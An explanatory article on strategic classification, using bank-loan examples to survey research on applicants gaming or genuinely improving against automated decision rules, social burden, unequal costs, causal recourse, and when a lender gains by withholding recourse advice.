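# Strategic classification and the withholding of recourse by automated decision systems

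## The game between a decision-maker and the people it judges

Strategic classification, a field between machine learning and game theory, studies rules that accept or reject people who can change the facts the rule uses. Lenders, universities, employers and online platforms apply such rules, and many now have a computer learn them from past cases. This works only if future cases resemble past ones. But people who know how a rule works, or think they do, have a reason to make themselves look different, and when they do, new cases no longer resemble the old ones. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start to aim at it.

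Most research in the field is about how to keep a rule accurate under this pressure. Some more recent work is about what the decision-maker should tell the people it turns down, and whether it might do better to tell them nothing.

Suppose a bank rejects a loan application, and the applicant asks what she would have to change to get the loan. The bank is the decision-maker, because it sets the rule and applies it. Its software used her income, debts, payment record and number of open accounts, which are her features. The function that turns features into a yes or a no is the classifier, or the rule. If the bank replies that she would have got the loan with $3,000 less debt, it has given her recourse, which is a change she can really make that would turn the rejection into an acceptance, along with the advice that names it. If the bank could work out that answer but keeps it to itself, it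 is withholding recourse.

The bank has an interest in what she does next. If she pays down the debt from her earnings, she becomes more likely to repay the new loan, which is an improvement. If she moves the debt into a relative's name for a month, the bank sees the same lower figure, but she is no safer a borrower than before. This is manipulation, or gaming. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes the two by cause. Some features help cause the outcome the decision-maker wants to predict, so changing them changes the person's real qualification. Others, like the number of credit cards someone holds, are only proxies for that outcome.

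Gaming need not involve lying or breaking a rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a school that notices that the number of books in a child's home predicts success in class well. If the school starts to admit pupils on that basis, parents can raise the number by filling an attic with books that nobody reads, which teaches the child nothing.

Either kind of change requires money, time or effort from the applicant. A cost function c(x, x') measures how much is required to go from features x to features x'.

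### The model

Hardt and colleagues modeled this situation as a game in which the decision-maker moves first and the applicants move second. The decision-maker's rule is a function f, where f(x) = 1 if the rule accepts someone with features x and f(x) = 0 if it rejects them. Acceptance is worth 1 to every applicant. (The original paper uses +1 and −1 for the two outcomes, so acceptance is worth 2 there, but nothing else changes.) The game has three steps.

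1. The decision-maker knows how features vary across the population, which people are truly qualified, and what it costs them to change. It commits to a rule f and publishes it.
2. Each applicant, starting from features x, reads the rule and moves to the features x' that maximise f(x') − c(x, x'). This move is the applicant's best response.
3. The decision-maker applies f to the new features. It has judged an applicant correctly if the verdict matches what that person deserved on the original features x.

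In the best response, applicants whom the rule already accepts keep their current features. Those it rejects find the accepted set of features with the lowest cost to reach, and move there if that cost is below 1. If the cost is above 1, they keep their current features and are rejected.

Under a published rule, the decision-maker accepts everyone who already meets the standard, and also everyone who can reach it for less than acceptance is worth to them. It should therefore choose f by considering whom it will end up accepting, which usually means publishing a stricter standard than the one it cares about. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits and the other responds after seeing the commitment.

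How hard it is to find the best rule depends on the cost function. Hardt and colleagues get their main positive result for costs they call separable. Roughly, each set of features has a score, and the cost of moving from one set to another is the new score minus the old one, or zero if the difference is negative. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs whatever 50 books cost. If an applicant is willing to bear the cost of reaching some acceptable set of features, they are also willing to bear the cost of reaching the acceptable set with the lowest score. The decision-maker therefore loses nothing by using a rule of the form "accept everyone whose features have a score of at least t", and a modest sample of past cases is enough to find t.

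Under separable costs, the best published rule ranks people by how hard their features are to acquire. A feature that is easy to acquire gets little weight, however well it predicts. The result guarantees the decision-maker only that this rule performs nearly as well as any published rule could, and that performance may still be poor if the difficulty of acquiring features has little to do with merit.

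Hardt and colleagues proved that without the assumption of separable costs, even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. This result covers costs that behave like ordinary distances. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) extended the positive result for separable costs to applicants who value acceptance by different amounts. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) constructed an extremely simple family of rules that no amount of data is enough to learn once people respond to them. These results are reason not to treat the separable case, or the example below, as typical.

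Hardt and colleagues also tested their rule on 7,076 short reviews from the Brazilian site Apontador, half of them spam. They roughly estimated how hard each of 15 features would be to change, and compared their rule with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that doesn't account for gaming. Their rule was more accurate even with a small amount of gaming, and even when their estimates were somewhat wrong. But they calculated the gaming rather than observing how spammers responded to either rule.

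### From spam filters to applicants

The model was tested on spam because it grew out of spam filtering. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated the filter and the spammer as two players. Each feature of an email that the spammer alters reduces what he gains from it, because an email altered too far no longer sells anything. He gives up when this loss would exceed the value of getting through. The filter starts out naive, the spammer finds the disguise that beats it with the smallest loss, and the filter then adjusts to that disguise.

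Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, changed the order of moves. In their game, an email provider first commits to a filter, anticipating the spammer's response, and the spammer then responds knowing the filter. Hardt and colleagues kept this order but replaced the spammer with applicants, whose interests can align with the decision-maker's. When a good college admits a good student, for example, both benefit. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2019) points out that even spammers want their own messages delivered and have no wish to damage the filter for its own sake. A decision-maker that prepares for an opponent trying to do it as much harm as possible will therefore be stricter than it needs to be.

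If the decision-maker and the people it judges choose at the same moment, neither side can react to the other, and the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone. Brückner and Scheffer objected that this prediction fails once a spammer can probe the filter before writing the email. A companion paper, *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2011), defended the simultaneous version on the grounds that email providers and credit card companies do not publish their defences, so a model in which the other side sees everything is too pessimistic. The two papers differ over how much the people being judged know about the rule, and the case for or against giving recourse also depends heavily on how much they know.

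### A worked example

In a simple example, a bank sees one feature, a score between 0 and 1, and applicants' scores are spread evenly over that range. Applicants who start at 0.5 or above are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a score by an amount d through gaming costs d/0.2. A rise of 0.1 therefore costs 0.5, and a rise of 0.2 costs 1, the full value of acceptance, so no applicant will game the score by more than 0.2.

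A bank that ignores gaming sets its cutoff at 0.5, where qualification begins. The 20% of applicants who start between 0.3 and 0.5 then find it worthwhile to game their way up to 0.5, and the bank wrongly accepts them.

A bank that anticipates how applicants will respond publishes a cutoff of 0.7. Qualified applicants who start between 0.5 and 0.7 make the effort to raise their scores to 0.7, and the bank accepts them. Those who start below 0.5 would need to gain more than 0.2, so they don't try. The bank now makes no errors, even though its cutoff looks 0.2 too high.

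Qualified applicants bear the burden of this accuracy. The burden is 1 for an applicant who starts at 0.5 and falls to zero for one who starts at 0.7, so it averages 0.5 for those in between. Qualified applicants occupy the range from 0.5 to 1, and those between 0.5 and 0.7 make up two fifths of them. The average burden over all qualified applicants is therefore 0.2.

Applicants spend the same total on gaming under both cutoffs, because in each case a fifth of them spend 0.5 on average. Under the lower cutoff, unqualified people spend it to get an acceptance they should not have, while under the higher one, qualified people spend it to get an acceptance they already deserved. The spending is wasted in both cases because gaming changes nobody's real qualification.

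### Social burden

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) generalizes the payment of 0.2 into a measure called social burden. A rule's social burden is the average, over all qualified applicants, of the lowest cost at which each could be accepted. It includes that cost whether or not an applicant would choose to bear it, because Milli and colleagues wanted a measure that would hold up even if people do not respond as the model predicts.

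In the example, the burden is 5(t − 0.5)² for any cutoff t of 0.5 or more. The figures for four possible cutoffs are below.

| Published cutoff | Wrongly accepted (share of all applicants) | Wrongly rejected (share of all applicants) | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 0% | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 10% | 0.45 |

Milli and colleagues proved that the pattern is general, provided that it takes effort to acquire the features of people more likely to be qualified, takes more effort the further one goes, and takes none to go the other way. Under that condition, every rule is equivalent to a cutoff on the likelihood of being qualified. As the cutoff rises from the level that would be best if nobody gamed the rule, accuracy improves up to a peak and then falls, while the burden never falls. Any accuracy the decision-maker gains by guarding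 against gaming therefore comes with a heavier burden on qualified people.

A decision-maker can stop short of the peak. At 0.6, the bank in the example has removed half its errors for a quarter of the burden. Milli and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for an aid organisation after a natural disaster. The people who most need help are the least able to pay what it takes to look needy on paper, but the organisation also has to prevent people who game the system from taking all the aid.

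The order of moves also affects the burden. Suppose that the bank and applicants choose at the same time and guess each other's choices correctly. If applicants expect a cutoff of 0.5, a crowd of unqualified people will gather at exactly 0.5. A bank that foresaw this would set its cutoff a little higher, so 0.5 cannot be a stable outcome. If applicants expect 0.6, the crowd at 0.6 started between 0.4 and 0.6. Half of it is qualified, so the bank is just willing to accept it. The same argument holds for any cutoff from there up to 0.7, so simultaneous play can settle anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7. A bank that commits first picks the top of this range, where its own errors are fewest and the burden is greatest. Milli and colleagues also proved this in general, and took it as a reason to prefer the simultaneous outcomes.

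### Unequal costs

So far every applicant has faced the same costs, but wealthy applicants can hire tutors or buy followers that poor applicants can't afford. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies a population of two groups, one of which faces higher costs than the other for the same change of features. The decision-maker knows this but must publish a single rule for both, as it usually must when the groups differ by race or sex.

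Suppose that half of the bank's applicants, group B, face twice the cost of the rest, group A, for raising their scores by d: d/0.1 instead of d/0.2. Raising their scores by more than 0.1 is then not worthwhile for them. With a cutoff of 0.7, the bank still judges group A perfectly but rejects qualified members of B who start between 0.5 and 0.6. With a cutoff of 0.6, it judges B perfectly but accepts unqualified members of A who start between 0.4 and 0.5. Any cutoff between the two produces some errors of both kinds. Across this whole range, the errors total 5% of all applicants, and each one either favours A or hurts B. Hu and colleagues proved that errors in their model follow this pattern under any rule a sensible decision-maker would choose, whatever weights it puts on the two kinds of error.

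The burden is also unequal. At a cutoff of 0.7, it is 0.2 for group A and 0.4 for group B, and the gap grows with the cutoff. Milli and colleagues found that a gap can arise even when raising a score is equally hard for both groups, if qualified members of one group tend to start with lower scores. They examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who had repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who had done so. A lender that raises its cutoff to guard against gaming asks more of creditworthy Black applicants than of creditworthy white ones. These scores are real, but they assumed that each point takes a fixed amount of effort to gain, so the direction of the effect is much better supported than its size.

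Hu and colleagues show that lowering the disadvantaged group's costs, which seems the natural remedy, can backfire. Suppose the bank had settled on a threshold of 0.6, and a subsidy now brings group B's costs down to those of group A. The bank can now judge both groups perfectly at 0.7, so it raises the threshold. Members of A then pay more or lose an acceptance that they used to get. Almost all qualified members of B who start below 0.7 also pay more than before, because the higher threshold adds more to their costs than the subsidy removes. Only the bank gains, and no applicant in either group is better off. This does not happen in every case, but help with meeting a standard can leave people worse off if the standard changes in response.

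### What the result assumes

The perfect score at a cutoff of 0.7 depends on several assumptions, and the example shows roughly what it costs to drop each one.

- The rule stays fixed. People who paid to reach 0.7 have wasted their money if the bank has moved to 0.75 by the time it looks at them. A decision-maker that retrains its rule often enough in effect moves second, and *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) gives cases in which both sides prefer that order.
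- Everyone knows the rule. If nobody has heard of the cutoff of 0.7 and nobody moves, the bank wrongly rejects all those who start between 0.5 and 0.7. That is 20% of applicants, as many errors as it made by ignoring gaming altogether.
- The decision-maker knows the costs. If gaming is cheaper than the bank thinks, at d/0.3, people starting from 0.4 upwards get in and 10% of applicants are wrong acceptances. If it is dearer, at d/0.1, the bank wrongly rejects 10%.
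- Applicants respond exactly. Someone who starts at 0.51 must pay 0.95 for something worth 1. If people bother only when they come out at least 0.25 ahead, the bank loses everyone between 0.5 and 0.55.

The example also assumes that applicants can only game the system, whereas the loan applicant who pays off her debt becomes better qualified.

Researchers in the field acknowledge that it is not very realistic to assume applicants know the decision rule. Podimata writes that applicants seldom have full information about it, and traces the assumption to the Stackelberg tradition, in which the leader by convention announces its strategy. Hardt and colleagues had a further reason for the assumption. They regard secrecy as a weak defence because information leaks and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions, though they allow that in some cases a decision-maker may need it. A measure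 called the price of opacity compares the errors made by a hidden rule with those made by a published one.

The other assumptions have critics too. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) drops the assumption that the decision-maker knows how hard it is for each person to game a rule. Instead, the decision-maker learns by proposing one rule after another and observing how people respond. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) disputes the assumption that applicants are perfectly rational. Milli and colleagues themselves call exact best response a strong assumption. They point to self-published romance authors who traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. Knowledge of how the recommendations worked spread slowly and unevenly, and people got better at gaming them over time. For such cases, Milli and colleagues suggest that the decision-maker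 start at the lenient cutoff and tighten it gradually.

The model is still a fair description of a published points system with a clear pass mark, and a reference point for everything else. But at least two of the four listed assumptions fail for a rule that a computer has learned from data, that the operator updates regularly and that applicants have never seen.

### Where the advice went

The rejected applicant has no need to ask her question in this game, because each applicant can work out the lowest-cost route to acceptance alone, and recourse advice would name that same route. Someone with a score of 0.6 who can see that the cutoff is 0.7 already knows that she needs another 0.1 and that getting it by gaming will cost her 0.5. A bank that refused to send her a letter saying so would be withholding nothing she didn't know.

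Advice matters when people do not know the rule, or know it but cannot work out what to do about it. Dalvi and colleagues gave their spammer every parameter of a fairly simple filter, and finding the lowest-cost disguise was still NP-hard, although the right algorithm could quickly find a good approximation. A loan applicant facing a published model with hundreds of inputs has no such algorithm. Milli and colleagues treat ignorance of the rule as part of the cost function. Students from poor families know less about how selective colleges admit people, so the model gives them a higher cost of changing their applications. This is a reasonable shortcut for studying who bears the burden. It does not help a bank decide whether to advise an applicant, because the model includes information only as part of the applicant's cost, not as something the bank can choose to provide.

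When the rule is secret, advice both gives the applicant a way to be accepted and reveals a set of features that the rule accepts, usually one close to the line between acceptance and rejection. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) builds its model on these two effects. An applicant who learns what an acceptable file looks like can either follow the advice or fake a file that looks the same, and will choose whichever is easier.

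## Theory: when advice improves applicants and when it helps them game the rule

Whether a bank gains by advising a rejected applicant depends on whether the change it recommends makes her more likely to repay or only helps her game the rule.

Suppose the bank earns $1,000 when a borrower repays and loses $4,000 when one defaults. It breaks even on someone with an 80% chance of repaying, so it turns down an applicant whose chance is 60%. If she pays off an old debt and her chance rises to 90%, lending to her earns the bank $500 on average. If she instead opens an extra account because the classifier gives higher scores to people with several, her chance stays at 60% and lending to her loses $1,000 on average. Either change would get her accepted, but the bank gains only by advising her to pay off the debt.

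If a repaid loan earns the bank ρ and a default loses it λ, the bank profits from giving advice only when the advice raises the applicant's chance of repaying above λ/(ρ + λ). *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2026) uses these payoffs in a model of banks and applicants, and assumes that faking a better application costs less than becoming a better borrower. If that assumption holds and the bank cannot detect fakes, an applicant who learns only which figures the bank wants to see will fake them.

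### Making the useful effort worthwhile

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked when a decision-maker who sees only people's features, not their effort, can still get them to choose the useful activity. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities, each of which raises one or more features at its own rate. The decision-maker turns the features into a score, which the person tries to maximize.

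Their example is a student whose grade combines a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to the one mark it affects. Cheating or copying is then the faster way to raise a single mark. But matching one hour of studying would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, so studying is the fastest way to raise both.

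The teacher can encourage studying by choosing the right weights. If the test and the homework each count for half, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating on the test or copying homework adds 1.5. If the test counts for everything, cheating adds 3 points and studying still adds 2, so the student cheats. Any weight on the test between one third and two thirds makes studying the best use of time, as long as each extra hour adds as much as the last.

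If studying added only 1 point an hour to each mark, 20 minutes of cheating and 20 of copying would match an hour of it, and no weighting would make a rational student study. The condition for some weighting to work is:

(studying's effect on the test ÷ cheating's effect on the test) + (studying's effect on homework ÷ copying's effect on homework) ≥ 1

The sum is 4/3 when studying adds 2 points and 2/3 when it adds 1. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the same idea covers any number of activities and features. A decision-maker can induce an activity exactly when no mix of other activities yields features at least as good for less effort. They also showed that if any rule that never lowers someone's score for doing better on all features can induce the activity, a weighted sum of the features can too. Diminishing returns change which weights work but don't affect whether such weights exist.

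The result suggests that the bank might base its rule on both the applicant's debt and her record of punctual payment. She can lower her debt figure faster by moving a debt into a relative's name than by paying it off, but moving it adds no months of punctual payment to her record. Giving weight to both features can therefore make honest repayment the easier route. A letter that mentions only the debt figure gives her a reason to hide the debt.

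This model differs from a bank's situation in two ways. People in the model always want a higher score, while a loan applicant can stop once she passes. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) deals with applicants who want only a reasonably high chance of passing, and who may not fully understand the rule or how their features affect one another. The more serious difference is that Kleinberg and Raghavan assume the decision-maker knows what each activity does. A teacher knows that students learn by studying and not by cheating, but a bank whose classifier has found a pattern in past loans may not know why the pattern holds.

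### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that a decision-maker cannot get around this ignorance. They describe a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and add to. Rewarding contributions produces better engineers if contributing teaches people to write better code. But skilled engineers may simply be more inclined to contribute, and then the rule produces contributions without any extra skill. Either explanation could account for the link between contributions and skill in the company's records.

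Miller and colleagues define the improvement a rule brings about as the average outcome after people respond to it, minus the average outcome before. If the difference is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming.

The proof starts with a hypothetical procedure that takes past records and the costs of changing features, and either returns a rule that brings about improvement or reports that none exists. Suppose one of two facts about people, A and B, directly causes the other, but nobody knows which, and the procedure is asked for a rule that improves B when people can change only A. If A causes B, such a rule exists and the procedure must find it. If B causes A, changing A does nothing to B, so the procedure must report that no rule exists. The result therefore shows which fact causes the other, and repeating the question for every linked pair recovers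 the whole causal structure. The proof assumes that wherever one thing causes another, some change to the cause improves the effect on average.

Records alone cannot always show which of two things causes the other, so a procedure that always succeeds needs further evidence, such as an experiment. Miller and colleagues conclude that attempts to design good incentives without causal reasoning are unlikely to succeed, but not that good incentives are impossible.

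Removing every non-causal feature isn't a complete solution either, because a rule that uses only such a feature can still lead people to improve. Miller and colleagues construct a case where this happens because changing the feature together with a real cause is easier than changing it alone. For example, if the easiest way to produce more open-source code is to learn to program better first, a rule that counts contributions will lead to some improvement in skill.

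A classifier trained only to predict will use both causes and proxies. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, give the example of a lender that sees income and education. Income may help people repay, while education may predict repayment only because both reflect social background. Using both features is sensible as long as applicants don't change their behaviour in response. But if the lender uses the classifier to generate advice, a search for the easiest change that would reverse a rejection will favour features that are easy to change, whether or not they affect repayment. High accuracy on past loans doesn't show that changing those features will help anyone repay.

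*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a hospital that uses a classifier to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. The classifier uses symptoms because they predict infection well, so a coughing visitor may be advised to take cough drops. She can follow this advice in good faith and remain just as infectious. The hospital could make the classifier ignore symptoms, but would then lose one of its better predictors.

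### How honest advice can lower accuracy

Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) show in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that advice can make a classifier less accurate even when it names real causes. They study two extremes. In the case they call compliant, an applicant who changes her features becomes as likely to repay as people who already had those features. In the defiant case, her chance of repaying stays the same, whether or not she meant to deceive anyone. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) assumes the compliant case, so the decision-maker does not have to sort features into causes and proxies beforehand.

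Recourse usually names the easiest change that leads to acceptance, which moves the applicant exactly to the line between rejection and acceptance. If the classifier makes as few errors as possible, people on that line are typically as likely to default as to repay, since otherwise moving the line would reduce errors. The advice therefore moves people from where the classifier's predictions were fairly reliable to where they are right only about half the time.

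The bank with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 can illustrate this if the score is now the applicant's chance of repaying. A repaid loan earns as much as a default loses, so the bank's best cutoff is 0.5. Without advice, applicants don't know the cutoff and nobody changes their score. With advice, a rejected applicant raises her score to the cutoff if she is within 0.2 of it.

| Policy | Cutoff | Wrong decisions | Repaid loans minus defaults, per 100 applicants |
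|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.5 | 25% | 25 |
| Advice, and the improvement is real | 0.5 | 27% | 25 |
| Advice, and only the score changes | 0.5 | 29% | 21 |
| Advice planned for, and the improvement is real | 0.7 | 23% | 29 |
| Advice planned for, and only the score changes | 0.7 | 25% | 25 |

With the cutoff at 0.5, the advice moves the fifth of applicants who start between 0.3 and 0.5. Rejecting them would have been a mistake 40% of the time on average. Accepting them is a mistake 50% of the time if they have really improved, and 60% of the time if they haven't.

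The money column matters here because accuracy gives no credit for turning a poor risk into a better one. If an applicant's chance of repaying rises from 20% to 70%, lending to her becomes profitable on average for this bank. Yet she adds to its expected errors, because rejecting her would have been wrong 20% of the time and accepting her is wrong 30% of the time. When applicants really improve but stop at the line, the bank neither gains nor loses money on average. Half of these new borrowers default, however, which Fokkema and colleagues regard as a harm to the borrowers as well as the lender.

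Fokkema and colleagues proved that advising rejected applicants how to cross the decision line makes the most accurate possible classifier less accurate, if applicants on the line are equally likely to have a good or bad outcome. This holds however many of them take the advice, provided that some do and that larger changes are harder to make. In an example with two overlapping bell-shaped groups, errors rise from about 10% to 31% when everyone takes the advice and really improves, and to 50% when everyone takes it but nobody improves. An imperfect classifier also becomes less accurate if the people who take the advice were clearly more likely than not to deserve rejection. Some newer methods recommend going further past the line, but Fokkema and colleagues point out that these methods don't take into account the chance of a good outcome there, so any gain in accuracy is luck.

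Experiments by Fokkema and colleagues mostly support this result. On two of three artificial datasets, errors rose for all ten classifiers they tried. For gradient-boosted trees, a common type, the error rate rose from 7% to 25% on one of these datasets and from 14% to 35% on the other. The clearest exception on the third dataset was a classifier that fit the data so poorly that it was already wrong about half the time. On American census data, errors rose in most cases, although with one method of generating advice they fell from 15% to 5% for gradient-boosted trees. On a set of credit records, the estimates suggested a fall but were too noisy to confirm it. Nobody in these datasets received advice. Fokkema and colleagues used a separate model to estimate how people would have turned out, assuming the improvement was real, so the experiments test the mechanism and not how real borrowers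 behave.

### Planning for the advice

Fokkema and colleagues show that a bank that knows it will have to give advice can offset the effect by raising its cutoff until it accepts exactly the people it would have accepted without advice. In the example, that cutoff is 0.7.

If the advice changes only scores, errors return to 25%, and applicants who start between 0.5 and 0.7 bear the burden of the stricter cutoff, as they did under the published rule. If the advice actually improves applicants, errors fall to 23% and the bank earns more than it would without advice.

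But even then, nobody gets a loan because of the advice. Everyone who starts below 0.5 is still refused, and those between 0.5 and 0.7 must become safer borrowers to get loans they would have received without it. A duty to tell people how to be accepted can therefore lead to a stricter rule that benefits the decision-maker rather than applicants.

Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial and needs rethinking. They say that pointing to exceptions is no defence, because a practice should help nearly all the time before anyone adopts it broadly, which is a high standard. Their results are better evidence against advice that aims for the nearest point of acceptance than against advice in general.

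### Advice designed around causes

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) had already criticized nearest-point advice for a different reason, which is that it ignores how changing one feature affects others. Suppose a bank accepts anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance comes to at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. The standard advice would be to reach a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in her position save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to her balance. The paper's method therefore looks for the easiest action that would get her accepted once its effects on other features are counted, instead of the easiest set of new feature values to reach.

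This makes advice less demanding and more dependable for the applicant, but the target is still acceptance. König and colleagues point out that such a method can recommend cough drops. Their alternative considers only actions on the causes of the good outcome, and recommends the least demanding one that gives the person a chosen probability of that outcome. The bank in the example could aim for a 70% chance of repayment instead of 50%, and would then make money on everyone who followed the advice.

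König and colleagues also argue that a decision-maker who guarantees acceptance for a change that improves nothing has committed itself to misclassifying people. Without the guarantee, an applicant may do the work and then find that the classifier has changed. But any accurate classifier should accept applicants who have really improved. In their simulations, the method led to both improvement and acceptance, given correct causal knowledge. Few lenders have the causal knowledge that either version of the method needs. The most precise version needs a full model of how the features and the outcome produce one another. The simpler version needs only a map of which variables cause which, with no hidden common causes, but it predicts less well for any one person.

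Góis and colleagues give conditions under which a demanding rule makes no errors once people have responded to it. The rule must use only causal features, the outcome must be uncertain only within a limited range of those features, and everyone in that range must be able to move to the top of it. If the bar is set there, every applicant whose outcome was uncertain improves enough to make success certain. The example above doesn't meet these conditions, because nobody in it is certain to repay until their score reaches 1.

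If even well-designed advice leaks, other applicants can fake the changes it recommends without making them. *To Give or Not to Give?* centers on this problem. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) finds that recourse from strict institutions can lead all unqualified users to improve, but it assumes that those institutions can detect cheating after giving the advice.

### When both sides want the right answer

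In the models discussed so far, every applicant wants to be accepted, deserving or not. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, consider people who want the classifier to be right about them. An online shopper, for instance, wants a site to recommend coats she will like. Levanon and Rosenfeld call incentives aligned when some rule makes no more errors after people adjust their features than the best rule would make if nobody adjusted. When incentives are aligned, the system does best to explain its model clearly, because well-informed users correct its mistakes.

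They tested this with data on 290 shoppers and 300 coats, simulating shoppers who adjust their profiles until the predictions fit coats they already know. Incentives were aligned once each shopper knew four coats. When each shopper knew 24, a system that planned for the adjustments was up to 6.4% more accurate than one trained in the standard way.

Levanon and Rosenfeld contrast such services with loans and hiring, where the prediction is about the user rather than for her. But some loan applicants are more like the shopper than this contrast suggests. If a default would ruin a borrower, she has reason to want the loan only if she can repay it. When she is unsure whether she can, a correct rejection with advice on how to become able to repay serves both her and the bank. An applicant who expects to default wants the money regardless, and the bank often cannot tell from the file which kind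 of applicant it is advising.

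## Theory: when a decision-maker gains by withholding recourse

Advice to one applicant can reach many others. People applying to graduate school compare results on the website GradCafe, and borrowers can look up other borrowers' details on the lending platform LendingClub. A bank that gives recourse therefore has to consider everyone who might read the advice. In *To Give or Not to Give?*, Yatong Chen, Andrew Estornell, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and Yang Liu model this problem and conclude that a decision-maker that cares only about its own results will often withhold recourse from most of the people it rejects, and sometimes from all of them.

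### How advice leaks

The decision-maker in this model trains a classifier to be as accurate as possible and leaves it unchanged. Applicants don't know the rule. The game then has four steps.

1. The classifier accepts some applicants and rejects the rest, and those it rejects ask for advice.
2. The decision-maker works out, for each of them, the lowest-cost real change that would lead to acceptance. It then chooses whom to tell.
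3. Each piece of advice becomes public with probability p. So does the file of each applicant whom the classifier accepted at the start.
4. Rejected applicants look at what has become public. Those with advice compare the cost of following it with the cost of copying the public profile that is easiest to fake. They choose the cheaper option, or do nothing if both cost more than acceptance is worth. Those without advice can only copy or do nothing.

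Anyone who makes the real change becomes as likely to repay as other people with the same features, while anyone who only copies those features stays as risky as before. The bank sees only the reported features, so it cannot tell the two apart.

The decision-maker maximises true positives minus false positives, so a repaid loan counts as +1 and a default as −1. An accepted applicant who repays with probability q is worth 2q − 1 on average. If the classifier does better than guessing, people with accepted features repay at least half the time and people with rejected features at most half the time. So, on average, the bank never loses when someone follows its advice and never gains when someone copies.

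Leaked advice is more useful to a rejected applicant who wants to cheat by copying than the file of a typical accepted applicant. The advice describes someone who only just passes, so the applicant has to falsify less to match it.

### An illustrative break-even case

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the mechanism works. Suppose an applicant who follows the bank's advice will have an 80% chance of repaying, so that she is worth 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 to the bank. If the advice leaks, k other people will copy it. Each of them has a 30% chance of repaying and so costs the bank 0.4. The bank's expected gain from advising her is

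0.6 − p × 0.4 × k

which is negative once k is greater than 1.5/p. With p = 0.7, two copiers leave the bank 0.04 ahead and three leave it 0.24 behind, so it withholds the advice once three people would copy. With p = 0.2, it can put up with seven copiers and withholds only from eight. The applicant is equally willing to improve in every case, and whether she hears how depends on people she has never met.

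The example favors advice in two ways. First, a default costs the bank only as much as a repaid loan earns. If a default costs four times as much, as it did for the bank at the start of the previous section, the bank only breaks even on an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying, and it loses 2.5 on each copier instead of 0.4. The bank then has no reason to risk any leak.

The other is that following the advice makes her a fairly safe borrower. The easiest change would usually take her only as far as the cutoff, where, as Fokkema and colleagues pointed out, borrowers are typically as likely to default as to repay. She would then be worth 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 to the bank, which would withhold the advice if even one person might copy it. The case for withholding therefore depends partly on the type of advice in the model. Advice to go well past the cutoff would be worth more to the bank and harder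 to fake, though following it would take the applicant more effort.

### Choosing whom to advise

The bank cannot do this calculation separately for each applicant, because the same people might copy the advice given to several applicants. Suppose p is 0.7, two rejected applicants would both follow their advice, and the same three people would copy either piece if it leaked. Advising one applicant loses the bank 0.24, as before. Advising both earns it 1.2 from the two who improve. The chance that at least one piece leaks is 91%, and the three copiers then cost the bank 1.2 in total, so its expected loss from copying is about 1.09. The bank therefore gains about 0.11 by advising both applicants, although it would lose by advising either one alone. If a different three people would copy each piece, advising both would lose the bank 0.48.

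The bank therefore has to look for applicants whose advice would tempt the same copiers. *To Give or Not to Give?* proves that finding the best selection is NP-hard, even when every piece of advice is certain to leak. The proof uses the known hard problem of picking a given number of sets from a collection so that they contain as few distinct items as possible in total. Each set represents the people who would copy one piece of advice.

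The paper also proves that the problem is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns. Each further leak adds less new copying than the one before, because some of the people it would tempt are already copying. The paper recommends using this property to find a good selection with standard methods, but gives no guarantee of how close the result will be to the best one.

Diminishing returns also weaken the case for withholding advice when applicants already have other information to copy. Suppose the three potential copiers could instead fake the file of someone the bank has accepted, and that this file has an independent 70% chance of becoming public. The advice then adds to the copying only if it leaks and the file doesn't, which happens 21% of the time. The expected loss from advising one applicant falls from 0.84 to about 0.25, so the bank should now advise her.

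### What the simulations found

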